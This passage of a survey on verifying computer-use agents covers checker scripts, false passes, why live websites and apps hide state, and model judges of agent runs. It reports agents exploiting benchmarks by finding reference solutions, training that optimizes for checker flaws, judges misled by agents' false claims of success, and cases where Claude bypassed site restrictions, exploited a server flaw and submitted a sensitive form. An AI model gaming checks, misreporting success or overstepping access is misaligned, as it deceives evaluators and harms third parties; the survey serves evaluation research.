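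Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass unearned when it doesn't reflect a real solution. They count it as deliberate exploitation only if there is evidence of the method, of intent and of an effect on the grade. Otherwise, the fault may lie entirely with a weak checker. They had language models judge 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks, mostly of coding, command-line work and other tool use. The highest rates of exploitation came from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, where agents often found the reference solution:

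| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Exploitation rose over several generations of models and then fell sharply. Part of the fall at Anthropic comes from selection, since a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it and drop out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's exploitation rate was still 67%. The models didn't all have the same access to files and the network, so the table can't separate a model's inclination to exploit tasks from its opportunity to do so. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the rates that Luo and colleagues highlight are below 13%.

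Of the five benchmarks, only Agents' Last Exam includes work through a graphical interface. Agents in OSWorld may have similar opportunities, because the benchmark's machines are connected to the internet and, by Epoch AI's count, about 15% of its tasks need only a command line. Epoch AI notes that a model could find the target files online, but it knew of no model that had.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such openings with an automated auditor that tries to score without doing any task. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks. These scores show how far the benchmarks could be exploited, whereas Luo and colleagues measured what agents did. The ten benchmarks included OSWorld and WebArena, where the auditor could no longer exploit any task after three rounds of repairs.

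Luo and colleagues found in their case studies that a repair can block one route to an answer and leave another open. They therefore run new attempts on the repaired task and judge those too, and they check that a legitimate solution still passes.

Keeping reference data out of the agent's reach from the start is safer. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as filtering one of three similar tables. The checker runs inside the page, but the target values never appear in the page's text, element attributes or accessibility labels. The page also removes attributes that exist only for testing, and a scanner confirms that none remain on any page. Each task lists near-misses that must fail, such as filtering the wrong table or choosing the right filters without applying them.

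A success banner appears once the page reaches the correct state. An agent that tries one option after another can hit the right one within its 20 steps, even though the banner can't reveal the answer in advance. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a related problem in robot simulators, where an episode ends at the first state the checker accepts, even if the robot was only passing through it.

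Reference data can also leak into the result without any action by the agent. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a leak in τ-bench. The benchmark's reward function resets the database and runs the reference solution to compute the expected state, but never restores the agent's version. τ-bench's own program is unaffected because it records the agent's result before the reset. Chen's program scored each run after the reset, so it read the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. The database check passed 4,194 of 4,320 runs, but only 2,883 when Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean copy. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

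Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* that MedAgentBench, which simulates a health-record system, confirms each write to the agent without changing any record, a simplification that its designers documented. The grader accepts this confirmation as evidence. A pass therefore shows only that the agent sent the right request, which a real system could have silently discarded.

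### How many passes are wrong

Researchers have studied false passes much less than false failures. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that scripts had marked as failures, and Gan and colleagues corrected failures without reviewing passes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar gap in robot simulation, where benchmarks report success rates far more often than the error rates of their checks.

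One reason may be that a developer whose agent fails unfairly has a motive to complain, while nobody loses points from an undeserved pass. Passes are also harder to check than failures. A reviewer can overturn a failure by showing that the work meets the request, but confirming a pass requires ruling out a damaged file or a stray message anywhere on the machine.

The broadest comparison uses the web runs in *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which experts labelled for success and, separately, for side effects. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) gives the following results for the scripts:

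| Benchmark | Passes that experts confirmed (precision) | Correct runs that the script passed (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% |
| Whole collection | 83.8% | 55.9% |

About one WebArena pass in five was wrong by this measure. The scripts rejected even more correct attempts than they passed wrong ones, so the success rate they reported was too low. The true rate was about 1.5 times as high (precision of 0.790 divided by recall of 0.538). These figures are approximate because the expert labels also contain mistakes.

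On OSWorld-Verified, by contrast, Cui and colleagues found no false passes among about 200 passes by Claude Sonnet 4.5. By their count, the agent did roughly 125 tasks wrongly, and the script rejected them all. The true share of wrong runs that pass could still be as high as 3%. The two results come from different benchmarks and agents, and in both, reviewers who look mainly at screenshots could miss side effects.

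### What false passes do to training

How much harm false passes do in reinforcement learning depends on how often the model succeeds. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of wrong runs that the script passes, and b the share of correct runs that it fails. The script then rewards s(1 − b) of all runs correctly and (1 − s)a wrongly, so the share of rewarded runs that are correct is

s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a]

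This is the precision in the table above. If a quarter of the WebArena runs were correct, its figures would imply that a is about 5%. The next table uses that value and a stricter one, and sets b to 10%.

| True success rate s | Correct share of rewarded runs, a = 5% | Correct share of rewarded runs, a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 99% | 99.7% |

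A script that is good enough for a strong model can be harmful for a weak one. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets a third of its rewards for wrong work. If the script accepted only 1% of wrong attempts, the share of rewards given for correct work would rise from 67% to 91%, whereas never rejecting correct work would raise it only to 69%. When a model is learning tasks it can barely do, a slightly too strict script is usually the better choice, even though it leaves some valid work unrewarded.

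A rare false pass can strongly affect a training update. Suppose a model fails a task eight times, but the script wrongly passes one of the attempts. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the group weighting used in *CUA-Gym* gives the false pass a weight of about 2.6 and each of the other attempts about −0.4. A script that passed all eight attempts would do less damage here, because all the rewards would be equal.

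The formula treats a as fixed, but training can raise it. Zhang and colleagues observe that a system that improves itself against a flawed checker will optimize for the flaw, since it has no other way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose the model above keeps its true success rate of 10% but learns a shortcut that gets half of its wrong runs past the script. Its reported success rate rises from 13.5% to 54%, while the share of its rewards that go to correct runs falls from 67% to 17%. This would look like rapid progress to the developer, who would have to read a sample of the passing runs, or apply a check that wasn't used in training, to find out that the model had not improved.

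## Why real websites and desktops do not expose the state

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the cheapest black ink cartridge that will arrive by Friday. On WebArena's replica shop, a checker script could look up the order in the shop's database because the researchers run the shop. On a real shopping site, the script has no access to the operator's database, and the order costs real money. The cheapest cartridge may change while the agent is comparing prices, and the site may block the script or redesign its pages before anyone repeats the test.

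A checker script needs permission to read the result, a known starting state, something to compare the result with, and pages or files whose structure stays the same between runs. Researchers who build a benchmark have all of this because they control the software, but someone who uses an agent on another company's site controls very little of it.

### Permission to read

The shop's server holds the record of whether the cartridge is on order. The user can see part of that record on the order history page, and a script with the user's login could open the same page, much as WebArena's script opens a forum post. The page would probably show the item, the price and the delivery date, which is usually enough, but it might not show that the shop has held the payment for a fraud check. A login that can read the order history can usually also place orders, so the user would have to trust the checker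 as much as the agent.

Phone apps are harder for checker scripts to read. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 350 tasks in 94 widely used commercial apps, including the video editor CapCut and the social network rednote. These apps are closed-source and don't give outsiders access to their server databases, their API responses or a complete listing of what is on the screen. Sui and colleagues conclude that checks like those in AndroidWorld and OSWorld don't work on these apps.

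Some of an app's data is stored on the phone itself, but Android keeps other software from reading it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* documentation, Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then blocks apps from reading each other's data, much as a shared computer keeps people with separate accounts out of each other's files.

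Later versions of Android added further barriers. Newer apps have home directories that no other app can enter by default, and since Android 9 apps can't make their private files accessible to everyone. Android 10 and later also encrypt apps' internal storage, according to Android Developers' *Access app-specific files*. For structured data, such as a list of expenses, Android Developers recommends a private database.

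AndroidWorld can read these databases because the Android Debug Bridge has root access to its emulator, meaning administrator rights that override the sandbox. Ordinary phones don't normally come with root access. Microsoft noted in 2018 that Google's emulator image with the Play Store lacked it too. A researcher who installs commercial apps from the store in the usual way therefore loses the access that AndroidWorld's checks require.

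Most of AndroidWorld's database queries read a single app's database, such as the expense tracker's or the recipe manager's, so a checker installed as an ordinary app on a retail phone couldn't run them.

An app can, however, share chosen data through a content provider, a controlled channel to other apps. Android shares text messages this way with apps that have the user's permission, so a checker on a real phone could still look up the message to Jane. With permission, it could also read photos and videos in shared storage. It could read expenses only if the expense app's developer built such a channel.

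Desktops expose more state than websites do. A program running under the user's account can generally read that user's files, so a script could open a finished spreadsheet on an ordinary computer just as OSWorld's scripts do. Data inside a running application is less accessible. To reach it, Xie and colleagues had to open debugging ports and install an extension before the agent started. Users could prepare their own browser the same way, but another program on the computer might then use the open port to take over their logged-in sessions.

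A document in an online editor is stored on the provider's server, so a checker script with access to the desktop may still be unable to read it. Epoch AI notes that most evaluations leave out OSWorld's Google Drive tasks because of technical difficulties with Google accounts.

### A known start and a way back

Researchers can restore a replica shop's original database after a test, but on a real shop they can at most cancel the order. The cancellation leaves an entry in the account's history, a refund in progress and two or three emails, and it may come too late for a restaurant meal. A message is even harder to undo once the recipient has read it.

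Restoring a virtual machine doesn't cancel an order for a cartridge placed on a real shop's website. The snapshot returns the browser to its earlier state, but the order stays on the shop's server. The restored machine has no record of the order, and the shop will still send the cartridge.

Zhou and colleagues describe WebArena's transition function T as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always produces the same next state. On a live site, other people are acting at the same time. If eₜ stands for everything they do during step t, then

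sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

and no researcher can restore or replay eₜ. If another customer buys the last cartridge, an agent can fail with the same clicks that would have worked a minute earlier. Zhou and colleagues criticize AndroidEnv, the platform on which AndroidWorld was later built, for this reason: it used live Android apps, so it couldn't guarantee that a result was reproducible.

Dong and colleagues add that, on the web, an action's effect can depend on the user's login and on earlier events in the session. Two agents that start on the same page may therefore start in different states.

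A script that judges only one run doesn't need a reset. It could save the order history before the agent starts and compare it with the history afterwards, so that an old order wouldn't count as a new one. Without a reset, however, a second agent wouldn't start from the same state, and both benchmarks and training rely on repeated runs. When Rawles and colleagues measured how much an agent's success varied, they ran 20 trials of each task they selected. Running the cartridge task 20 times on a real shop could result in 20 real orders.

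### Something to compare the result with

A gold reference for "the cheapest cartridge" is correct only until prices or stock change. OSWorld handles live values with a getter that looks up the answer during evaluation, which works better for some questions than others.

Suppose that each price on a hotel site changes once a day on average, at random times, and that the getter reads the site ten minutes after the agent. The chance that one particular price has changed in between is

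1 − e^(−10/1440) ≈ 0.7%

For the cheapest of 50 hotels, the getter has to read 50 prices, and the chance that at least one has changed is

1 − e^(−50 × 10/1440) ≈ 29%

Most of those changes wouldn't affect which hotel is cheapest, so the share of wrong verdicts would be well below 29%. A reference stored a month earlier would very probably be out of date. The getter also has to retrieve the same offers that the agent sees, and a site may show different prices to visitors from another country or to logged-in members.

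A user's own request poses a different problem because nobody has prepared a reference answer for it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a black cartridge that fits their printer, arrives by Friday and costs less than the alternatives. The user hasn't said whether the price includes delivery or whether a refilled cartridge is acceptable. A benchmark's author would settle these questions while writing the checker script and could reword the instruction to match, but a user usually settles them when they see the result.

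Many requests in *AndroidDaily* are vaguer than this. One asks for a recently trending TV show to binge-watch, and another just says "play something funny". Of the 350 tasks, 173 (49.4%) involve finding or comparing information to support a decision. Access to the app's servers would settle few of these, because no database records which show this user would enjoy. Sui and colleagues write conditions for each task in advance, which is feasible for 350 benchmark tasks, but a user with a new request would have to write the conditions too.

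### OSWorld's tasks on live websites

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks, or roughly 36 of the 361 that Epoch AI reviewed, rely on live data from the internet. The same team wrote the scripts for these tasks and for those that stay inside the virtual machine, so comparing the two groups can help show what happens when researchers don't control the site. The comparison is rough because web tasks also differ from desktop tasks in other ways, and XLANG Lab's account of its repairs doesn't count each group's failures separately.

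XLANG Lab reported several kinds of failure fifteen months after the benchmark's release. Google's search and some shopping sites treated the agent as a bot. The car-hire site Budget.com had added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block programs but not people. Connections to the game store Steam timed out, and NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions. Other failures came from changes to the sites. Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison pages, Rentalcars.com began to load parts of its pages only when needed, and speedtest.net removed the CSV download that one task asked for.

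These changes can cause different scoring errors. A CAPTCHA can stop every agent from completing the task, as also happened in AssistantBench. A new page layout might give an agent no trouble but prevent the getter from finding the result, so the checker marks correct work as a failure.

The most fragile check that Epoch AI describes belongs to a task on the travel site TripAdvisor: find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. The script looks for certain elements on the page where the agent stops, and it locates them by absolute XPath. An absolute XPath gives an element's position by listing everything that encloses it, starting from the top of the page. A made-up example is

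`/html/body/div[2]/main/div[3]/span[1]`

which means the first span in the third div of the main part of the second div of the page. If TripAdvisor put a banner in a new div at the top of the page, the second div would become the third, and the script would look in the wrong place. A person might hardly notice the banner. Epoch AI found this check in a version of the benchmark that was newer than the July 2025 repairs.

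The repairs dealt with many of the failures, but most of them left some of the original weakness in place:

| Problem | What XLANG Lab did | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sites block automated visitors | Sent traffic through proxies (intermediate servers) and kept a single network address for tasks that need human verification | The site may block the new address too |
| A site has especially strong protection | Switched to a similar site, such as Ticketek in place of the ticket seller SeatGeek | The task no longer tests the site that blocked the agent |
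| Page structure changes | Updated the code that reads the page, or checked the page's address instead | Addresses change as well, as Apple's did |
| An address differs slightly from the expected one | Accepted approximate matches | A loose match may accept the wrong page |
| Bookings run out | Extended booking periods from four months to eight or more and replaced a venue that had become unavailable | The new venue may also become unavailable |
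| A page is likely to change again | Added a warning flag to the task | The flag doesn't repair the check |

A few unstable tasks can make up a noticeable share of the best agents' failures. If 12 of the 36 live tasks stopped working, they could account for a fifth of the roughly 60 tasks that Claude Opus 5 fails.

XLANG Lab began building controlled web pages for tasks that depend on outside sites, and says it would build more of them next time. OSWorld 2.0 went further, with 31 self-hosted sites.

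### Software chosen because scripts can read it

Replacing SeatGeek with Ticketek made the task easier to run because Ticketek was more accessible. Benchmark authors had made similar choices from the start.

Rawles and colleagues chose apps from popular categories, but required them to work without a login and store their data on the phone. They took the apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source software. Most have over a million downloads, but some stand in for better-known products, as Simple Calendar Pro does for Google Calendar.

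Xie and colleagues wrote their main set of tasks for Ubuntu and open-source applications, partly because these have more accessible APIs for setting up and evaluating tasks. Of the main programs, only Chrome and VS Code aren't open source. Another 43 tasks cover Windows, but users have to activate the software themselves for copyright reasons.

For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picked the four most prominent kinds of website: online shops, forums, code-sharing sites and content management systems. They then built their own versions from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. They say they avoided live sites because of CAPTCHAs, unpredictable changes to content and changes in configuration, all of which later affected OSWorld's live tasks.

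This selection may not make the benchmarks easier. Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps are often harder for an agent because they offer fewer shortcuts than popular commercial ones. Epoch AI suspects that OSWorld scores may understate agents' ability, since model developers probably focus on more widely used systems.

The choice of apps affects which tasks a benchmark can contain. An app that needs no account and stores all its data on the phone is unlikely to involve ordering food or a taxi. Sui and colleagues chose apps by download rankings and numbers of active users, so they included transport, shopping and food delivery apps. Tasks in these apps can involve real payments and bookings, which makes them closer to everyday phone use, but the researchers lost access to the apps' internal state.

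The error rates of checker scripts come mostly from software whose state the scripts can read. The 14% false-failure rate on OSWorld, for example, is for scripts that can read files and settings on a prepared machine. It is weak evidence of how accurate a script would be on a commercial shopping site where it could read only the order page.

### Mistakes on live sites

Xie and colleagues used virtual machines partly for safety, since an agent inside one can't do irreversible damage to the host computer. The virtual machine doesn't protect the websites the agent can reach.

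Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did things it should not have done on real sites and servers. In different cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

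Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

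A script can read the decisive record of a submission only after the agent has submitted something, and by then the harm may be done. A better checker would therefore not have stopped the form from reaching its recipient. A tester could stop the agent just before the last click, but that would leave no submission to check and would hide whether the agent would have clicked when it shouldn't have. *AndroidDaily* counts it as a failure when an agent pays for something the user only asked to preview, and on a live app the tester discovers this only after the money has been spent.

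On a replica, the agent can submit a form without anyone receiving it. Replicas are somewhat less realistic, though, because a copy may lack features of the original and a model may behave differently if it recognizes the copy.

### Where the state stays readable

Much useful work still leaves its result where a script can read it. If the user wants a spreadsheet sorted or photos renamed, the result is in files on the user's own machine. The script can copy those files before the run to record the starting state and make mistakes reversible. Someone still has to define what a correct result looks like.

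Some providers offer an API that lets users' own programs read account data, such as their calendar or code. An API usually returns data in a documented format, so a new banner on the page doesn't affect it. But it covers only what the provider chooses to expose, and it doesn't undo an invitation the agent has already sent.

Company systems come closer to benchmark conditions. WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, and its scripts check ServiceNow records and fields. Rawles and colleagues describe its reward as based on "cloud state" and list 29 task templates with an average of 622 variants each, or about 18,000 in all. Dong and colleagues audited a sample of WorkArena's verdicts and found none wrong.

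Whether a checker can read the state depends more on who grants access than on where the data is stored. ServiceNow runs in the cloud, so its records, like the cartridge order, are not stored on the user's own computer. But a company can give its own programs permission to read its ServiceNow records, while the shop's customer cannot give a program permission to read the shop's database.

A company can also keep a separate test copy of such a system and reset it between runs. Routine requests make the expected result easier to define, because an instruction to create a record with certain values already contains the values the script should find. However, Dong and colleagues warn that when a company tests agents in-house, the answers may end up in the internal search index the agent uses, or evaluation logs may later become training data. Once a workflow sends an order to a supplier, part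 of the result is again outside the company's control.

Some results of a task are not recorded on any computer. If an agent orders a printer cartridge, the shop may record that it sent the cartridge and the courier may record a delivery, but the parcel could still be with the wrong neighbour. A script with full access to both companies' databases could read these records, but only the user can confirm that the cartridge arrived and fits the printer.

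| Setting | What a script can read | What it can reset | What its author can know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica site, such as WebArena's shop | Pages, database and server records | The whole site | The starting data and usually the correct result |
| The user's own desktop | Files and many settings; data inside running programs only after preparation | Files, from a copy; the whole machine if it is virtual | The original files, but the correct result only if someone works it out |
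| Company system, such as ServiceNow | Records and fields that the company lets it read | A test copy, but not messages already sent outside | The required values in routine tasks |
| Third-party website | Pages open to the user's account, and an API if there is one | Very little; a cancelled order leaves traces | The request, but not future prices, stock or page layout |
| Commercial phone app | The screen, shared files and whatever data the app offers to others | Some local settings, but not orders or messages | The request, but rarely the correct result |
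| Offline outcome, such as a delivery | Other people's records of the event | Nothing | What should happen and when |

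## How success is judged when the state cannot be read

To check whether an agent had really ordered the ink cartridge, a person would look at the confirmation page and the order history, and perhaps wait for the parcel. Researchers who can't use a checker script rely on much the same evidence. They can judge a recording of the run, inspect the site or machine afterwards, or read the requests that the browser sent. They can also move the task to a replica site, where a script works again.

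### Judges that read the recording

WebVoyager, a 2024 paper on a web agent, used GPT-4V to judge whether each run had succeeded, based on the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The judge doesn't receive the full list of actions, and by default it sees only the last 30 screenshots of a long run. It may be misled by an answer the agent made up, and it can easily miss one decisive screenshot among dozens.

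WebJudge, which *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced in 2025, tries to fix both problems. A model first lists the key points of the task, then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Finally, it judges the run from those screenshots and the full action history, without using the agent's answer.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* goes further with the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase presented in April 2026. It takes these steps:

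1. A model writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria worth points, from the instruction alone. It doesn't see the run yet, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in one go tends to pick criteria that suit what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each. A price that appeared only at step 12 can therefore still count.
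3. It extracts the evidence and drops criteria that turned out not to apply. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only one of the two counts.
4. It scores the rubric from the actions, then again with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. A gap between the two scores can expose an invented result.
5. It looks for side effects that the rubric didn't foresee, such as a warranty the user never asked for.
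6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and locates the agent's mistakes.

The result consists of a process score, which is the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply, and a yes-or-no outcome. An agent that finds the right cartridge but reaches a login wall and has no password can earn full process credit, even though the outcome is a failure.

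The paper compares the three judges on 140 runs that its own experts labelled and on 106 that outside annotators labelled for Browserbase. Only about one in six of the Browserbase runs succeeded, so a judge that failed everything would agree with the human labels about 83% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A judge that fails every run has pₒ = pₑ, so its κ is 0. The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 88% of the Browserbase runs, and the agreement expected by chance was about 71%, so its κ is 0.17 / 0.29, or just under 0.6.

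In the table, each cell gives the result on the internal runs and then on the Browserbase runs.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs it passed | Correct runs it failed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
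| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. The Browserbase figure for correct runs is based on only about 18 runs. The newer model accounts for part of the improvement, although the paper credits the design instead. On the Browserbase runs, GPT-5.2 alone closes about half of the gap in κ between WebVoyager's judge and the Universal Verifier.

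The Browserbase result is also the fairer test because the developer tuned the verifier on the internal runs, where κ peaked at about 0.7 over 32 experiments. On the Browserbase runs, human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53 to 0.57, so a judge could hardly agree with their labels much more than that. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or the reasoning may simply have persuaded them.

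These error rates can badly distort a benchmark score. On the Browserbase runs, where the true success rate was about 17%, the original WebVoyager judge would give a score of 65%, with 15 points from correct runs and 50 from failed ones. The Universal Verifier would give 18%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for a better agent. With the Universal Verifier's error rates, an agent that succeeded 80% of the time would score 57%.

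Judges' error rates change, however. In its developers' test on 300 tasks, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people at a κ of 0.70, the same as two people agreed with each other. On newer runs its κ was 0.31 and 0.13, which suggests that a judge needs retesting whenever the agent or the tasks change.

### Why judges pass failed runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model judges on 1,019 runs from live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The labelling and review took about 800 hours of human work. The model judges received the last five screenshots of each run, along with the agent's actions and stated reasoning.

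Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. On a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which annotators had disagreed on, it scored 69.7% and the average judge scored 52%. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8.

The judges' false passes outnumbered their false failures by three to one, and two thirds of all errors came from accepting an incomplete task. Qwen3-VL-30B, one of the weakest judges, passed more than half of the failed runs.

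To find out why, Sun and colleagues changed what the judges received. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text of the actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's account, so a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is likely to be judged successful.

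That is probably part of the explanation, but removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Much of the useful text must therefore be in the action log, which records what the agent did, not what it believed. A judge of the cartridge order needs to know what the agent typed into the search box, which the last five screenshots may not show.

In 2025, *AgentRewardBench* found similar leniency in judges based on older models. None of its 12 judges reached 70% precision, so over 30% of the runs each one passed had failed, a higher share than for the benchmarks' own scripts. The judges recognized more of the successful runs than the scripts did, though, and the one based on GPT-4o with page text found 83.1% of them. Side effects were much harder to judge, and when a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

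In tests by Sun and colleagues, a majority vote of three leading judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. Rerunning a judge on the same recording changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. These changes average out in a benchmark score but matter in training, where each verdict counts.

Judging all 1,019 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents each. Sun and colleagues consider this too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training needs, so they trained an open 35-billion-parameter judge that gets 85.6% right at a small fraction of the price. Ten cents would add little to the cost of a long desktop task that takes several dollars to run, but it would be a large added expense when a small model makes thousands of short attempts.

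### Written guidelines for closed phone apps

For the commercial apps in AndroidDaily, Sui and colleagues give the judge more help by having a person write a guideline for each task. The guideline lists the operations the agent must carry out, the quality its output must have, and the things it must not do. For "order the cheapest black cartridge but let me confirm the payment", the guideline might require the agent to compare prices and forbid it to pay.

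The GRADE judge first goes through the run screen by screen and notes confirmed facts, price comparisons and obstacles, because a comparison may be visible for only one step. It then checks its notes against the guideline. Fixed rules settle conflicts, so an obstacle the agent never overcame can fail the run even if everything else looks right.

On 879 runs that people had reviewed in three rounds, GRADE agreed with the human label 87.37% of the time:

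| | GRADE passes | GRADE fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 188 | 25 |
| Failed run | 86 | 580 |

This corresponds to a κ of about 0.69. GRADE passed 13% of the failed runs and failed 12% of the correct ones. Failed runs were three times as common as correct ones, so 86 of its 274 passes (31%) were wrong. An agent that never succeeded could get 9.7%, the lowest score in AndroidDaily, from false passes alone.

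The choice of model affected agreement more than the procedure did. When GPT-4o replaced Gemini 3 Pro and everything else stayed the same, agreement fell to 65.64% and false passes rose from 86 to 279. Sui and colleagues traced most of these false passes to small visual details that the model overlooked, such as a wrong item in a list. Dropping the second stage and judging from the notes alone lowered agreement only to 84.76%.

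People overlook such details too. Five non-experts judged 100 visually ambiguous runs and matched the expert label in 49% to 60% of them without the guideline and 56% to 67% with it. GRADE matched the label in 72% without the guideline and 73% with it. At least on these difficult cases, the guideline helped people more than it helped GRADE.

A guideline takes the place of a script's comparator, written in prose and applied to screenshots, so it works on any app.

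### Inspecting the result after the run

A recording contains only what the agent displayed, so a judge that can also inspect the machine may find out more. Two papers from October 2026 describe such judges, and both systems are called VeriCUA.

**Google's VeriCUA.** Google and the University of Hong Kong built the *VeriCUA* that sorts evidence into trajectory, surface and persisted state. Once the agent has stopped, it proceeds as follows:

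1. It finds out which apps the machine has and how their databases are laid out.
2. It lists the requirements in the instruction and marks the essential ones.
3. It picks a check for each requirement, such as a database query, a file read or a fresh screenshot, and uses the result to choose the next one.
4. It combines the findings by fixed rules. One reliable reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, while refuting one takes two separate checks. The agent's own report can suggest where to look, but never confirms anything.
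5. If an essential requirement is still open and none has failed, it abstains.

In one AndroidWorld run, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler judges passed the run, but VeriCUA counted the files in the phone's media store and failed it.

The table compares its verdicts with those of the official scripts. ScienceBoard is a benchmark of scientific desktop software. The one-call judge uses the same model but gets only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it is a weak baseline.

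| Benchmark | One-call judge agrees with script | VeriCUA agrees (abstentions count as failures) | Failed runs VeriCUA passed | Runs VeriCUA decided | Agreement on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

Script errors explain some of the disagreement. The paper estimates that the official script was wrong in about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs counted as VeriCUA's false passes.

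Most of this system would not carry over to a third-party website or an ordinary phone. On AndroidWorld it had root access to the emulator, so it could read every store of data that the official script could. The paper includes a useful test of what happens without that access. On the same AndroidWorld runs, VeriCUA worked once with all its tools and once through the interface alone:

| | All tools | Interface only |
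|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 82% | 45% |
| Correct runs confirmed | 29 of 33 | 19 of 33 |
| Failed runs passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Agreement on decided runs | 95.1% | 87.9% |

Without the stored state, the judge reached no verdict on more than half of the runs, but it didn't pass more failed runs than it had with the state. The test is small. VeriCUA's tools can read the current screen but can't click, so a judge that could open the app's other pages might reach a verdict on more runs.

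VeriCUA can also judge a recording, searching back and forth through the screenshots for evidence. Across the whole OSReward collection, it judges 87.2% of runs correctly, against 87.0% for a single call to the same model, but on the hard runs it scores 70.4% against 57.0%. Part of that gain comes from judging more strictly, which helps because most of the hard runs are failures. When successful and failed runs count equally, the gain shrinks from 13 points to 3. VeriCUA uses about 350,000 tokens per run.

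The other *VeriCUA*, from Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua University and others, inspects the result by operating the interface. A small model, the judge, writes three to five checks, marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and decides whether more evidence is needed. If so, a separate model, the probe, clicks through the application to settle the unresolved checks, in at most two rounds of 15 steps.

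Only the judge is trained. It learns from whether its verdicts match the official scripts, with these rewards:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability p if it answered at once, and with probability q after using the probe. The expected rewards are 1.7p − 0.7 and q − 0.3, so inspection pays when

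p < (q + 0.4) / 1.7

If the probe would make the judge 90% reliable, the judge should inspect whenever its confidence is below about 76%. For simplicity, this threshold ignores the chance that the judge reaches no verdict.

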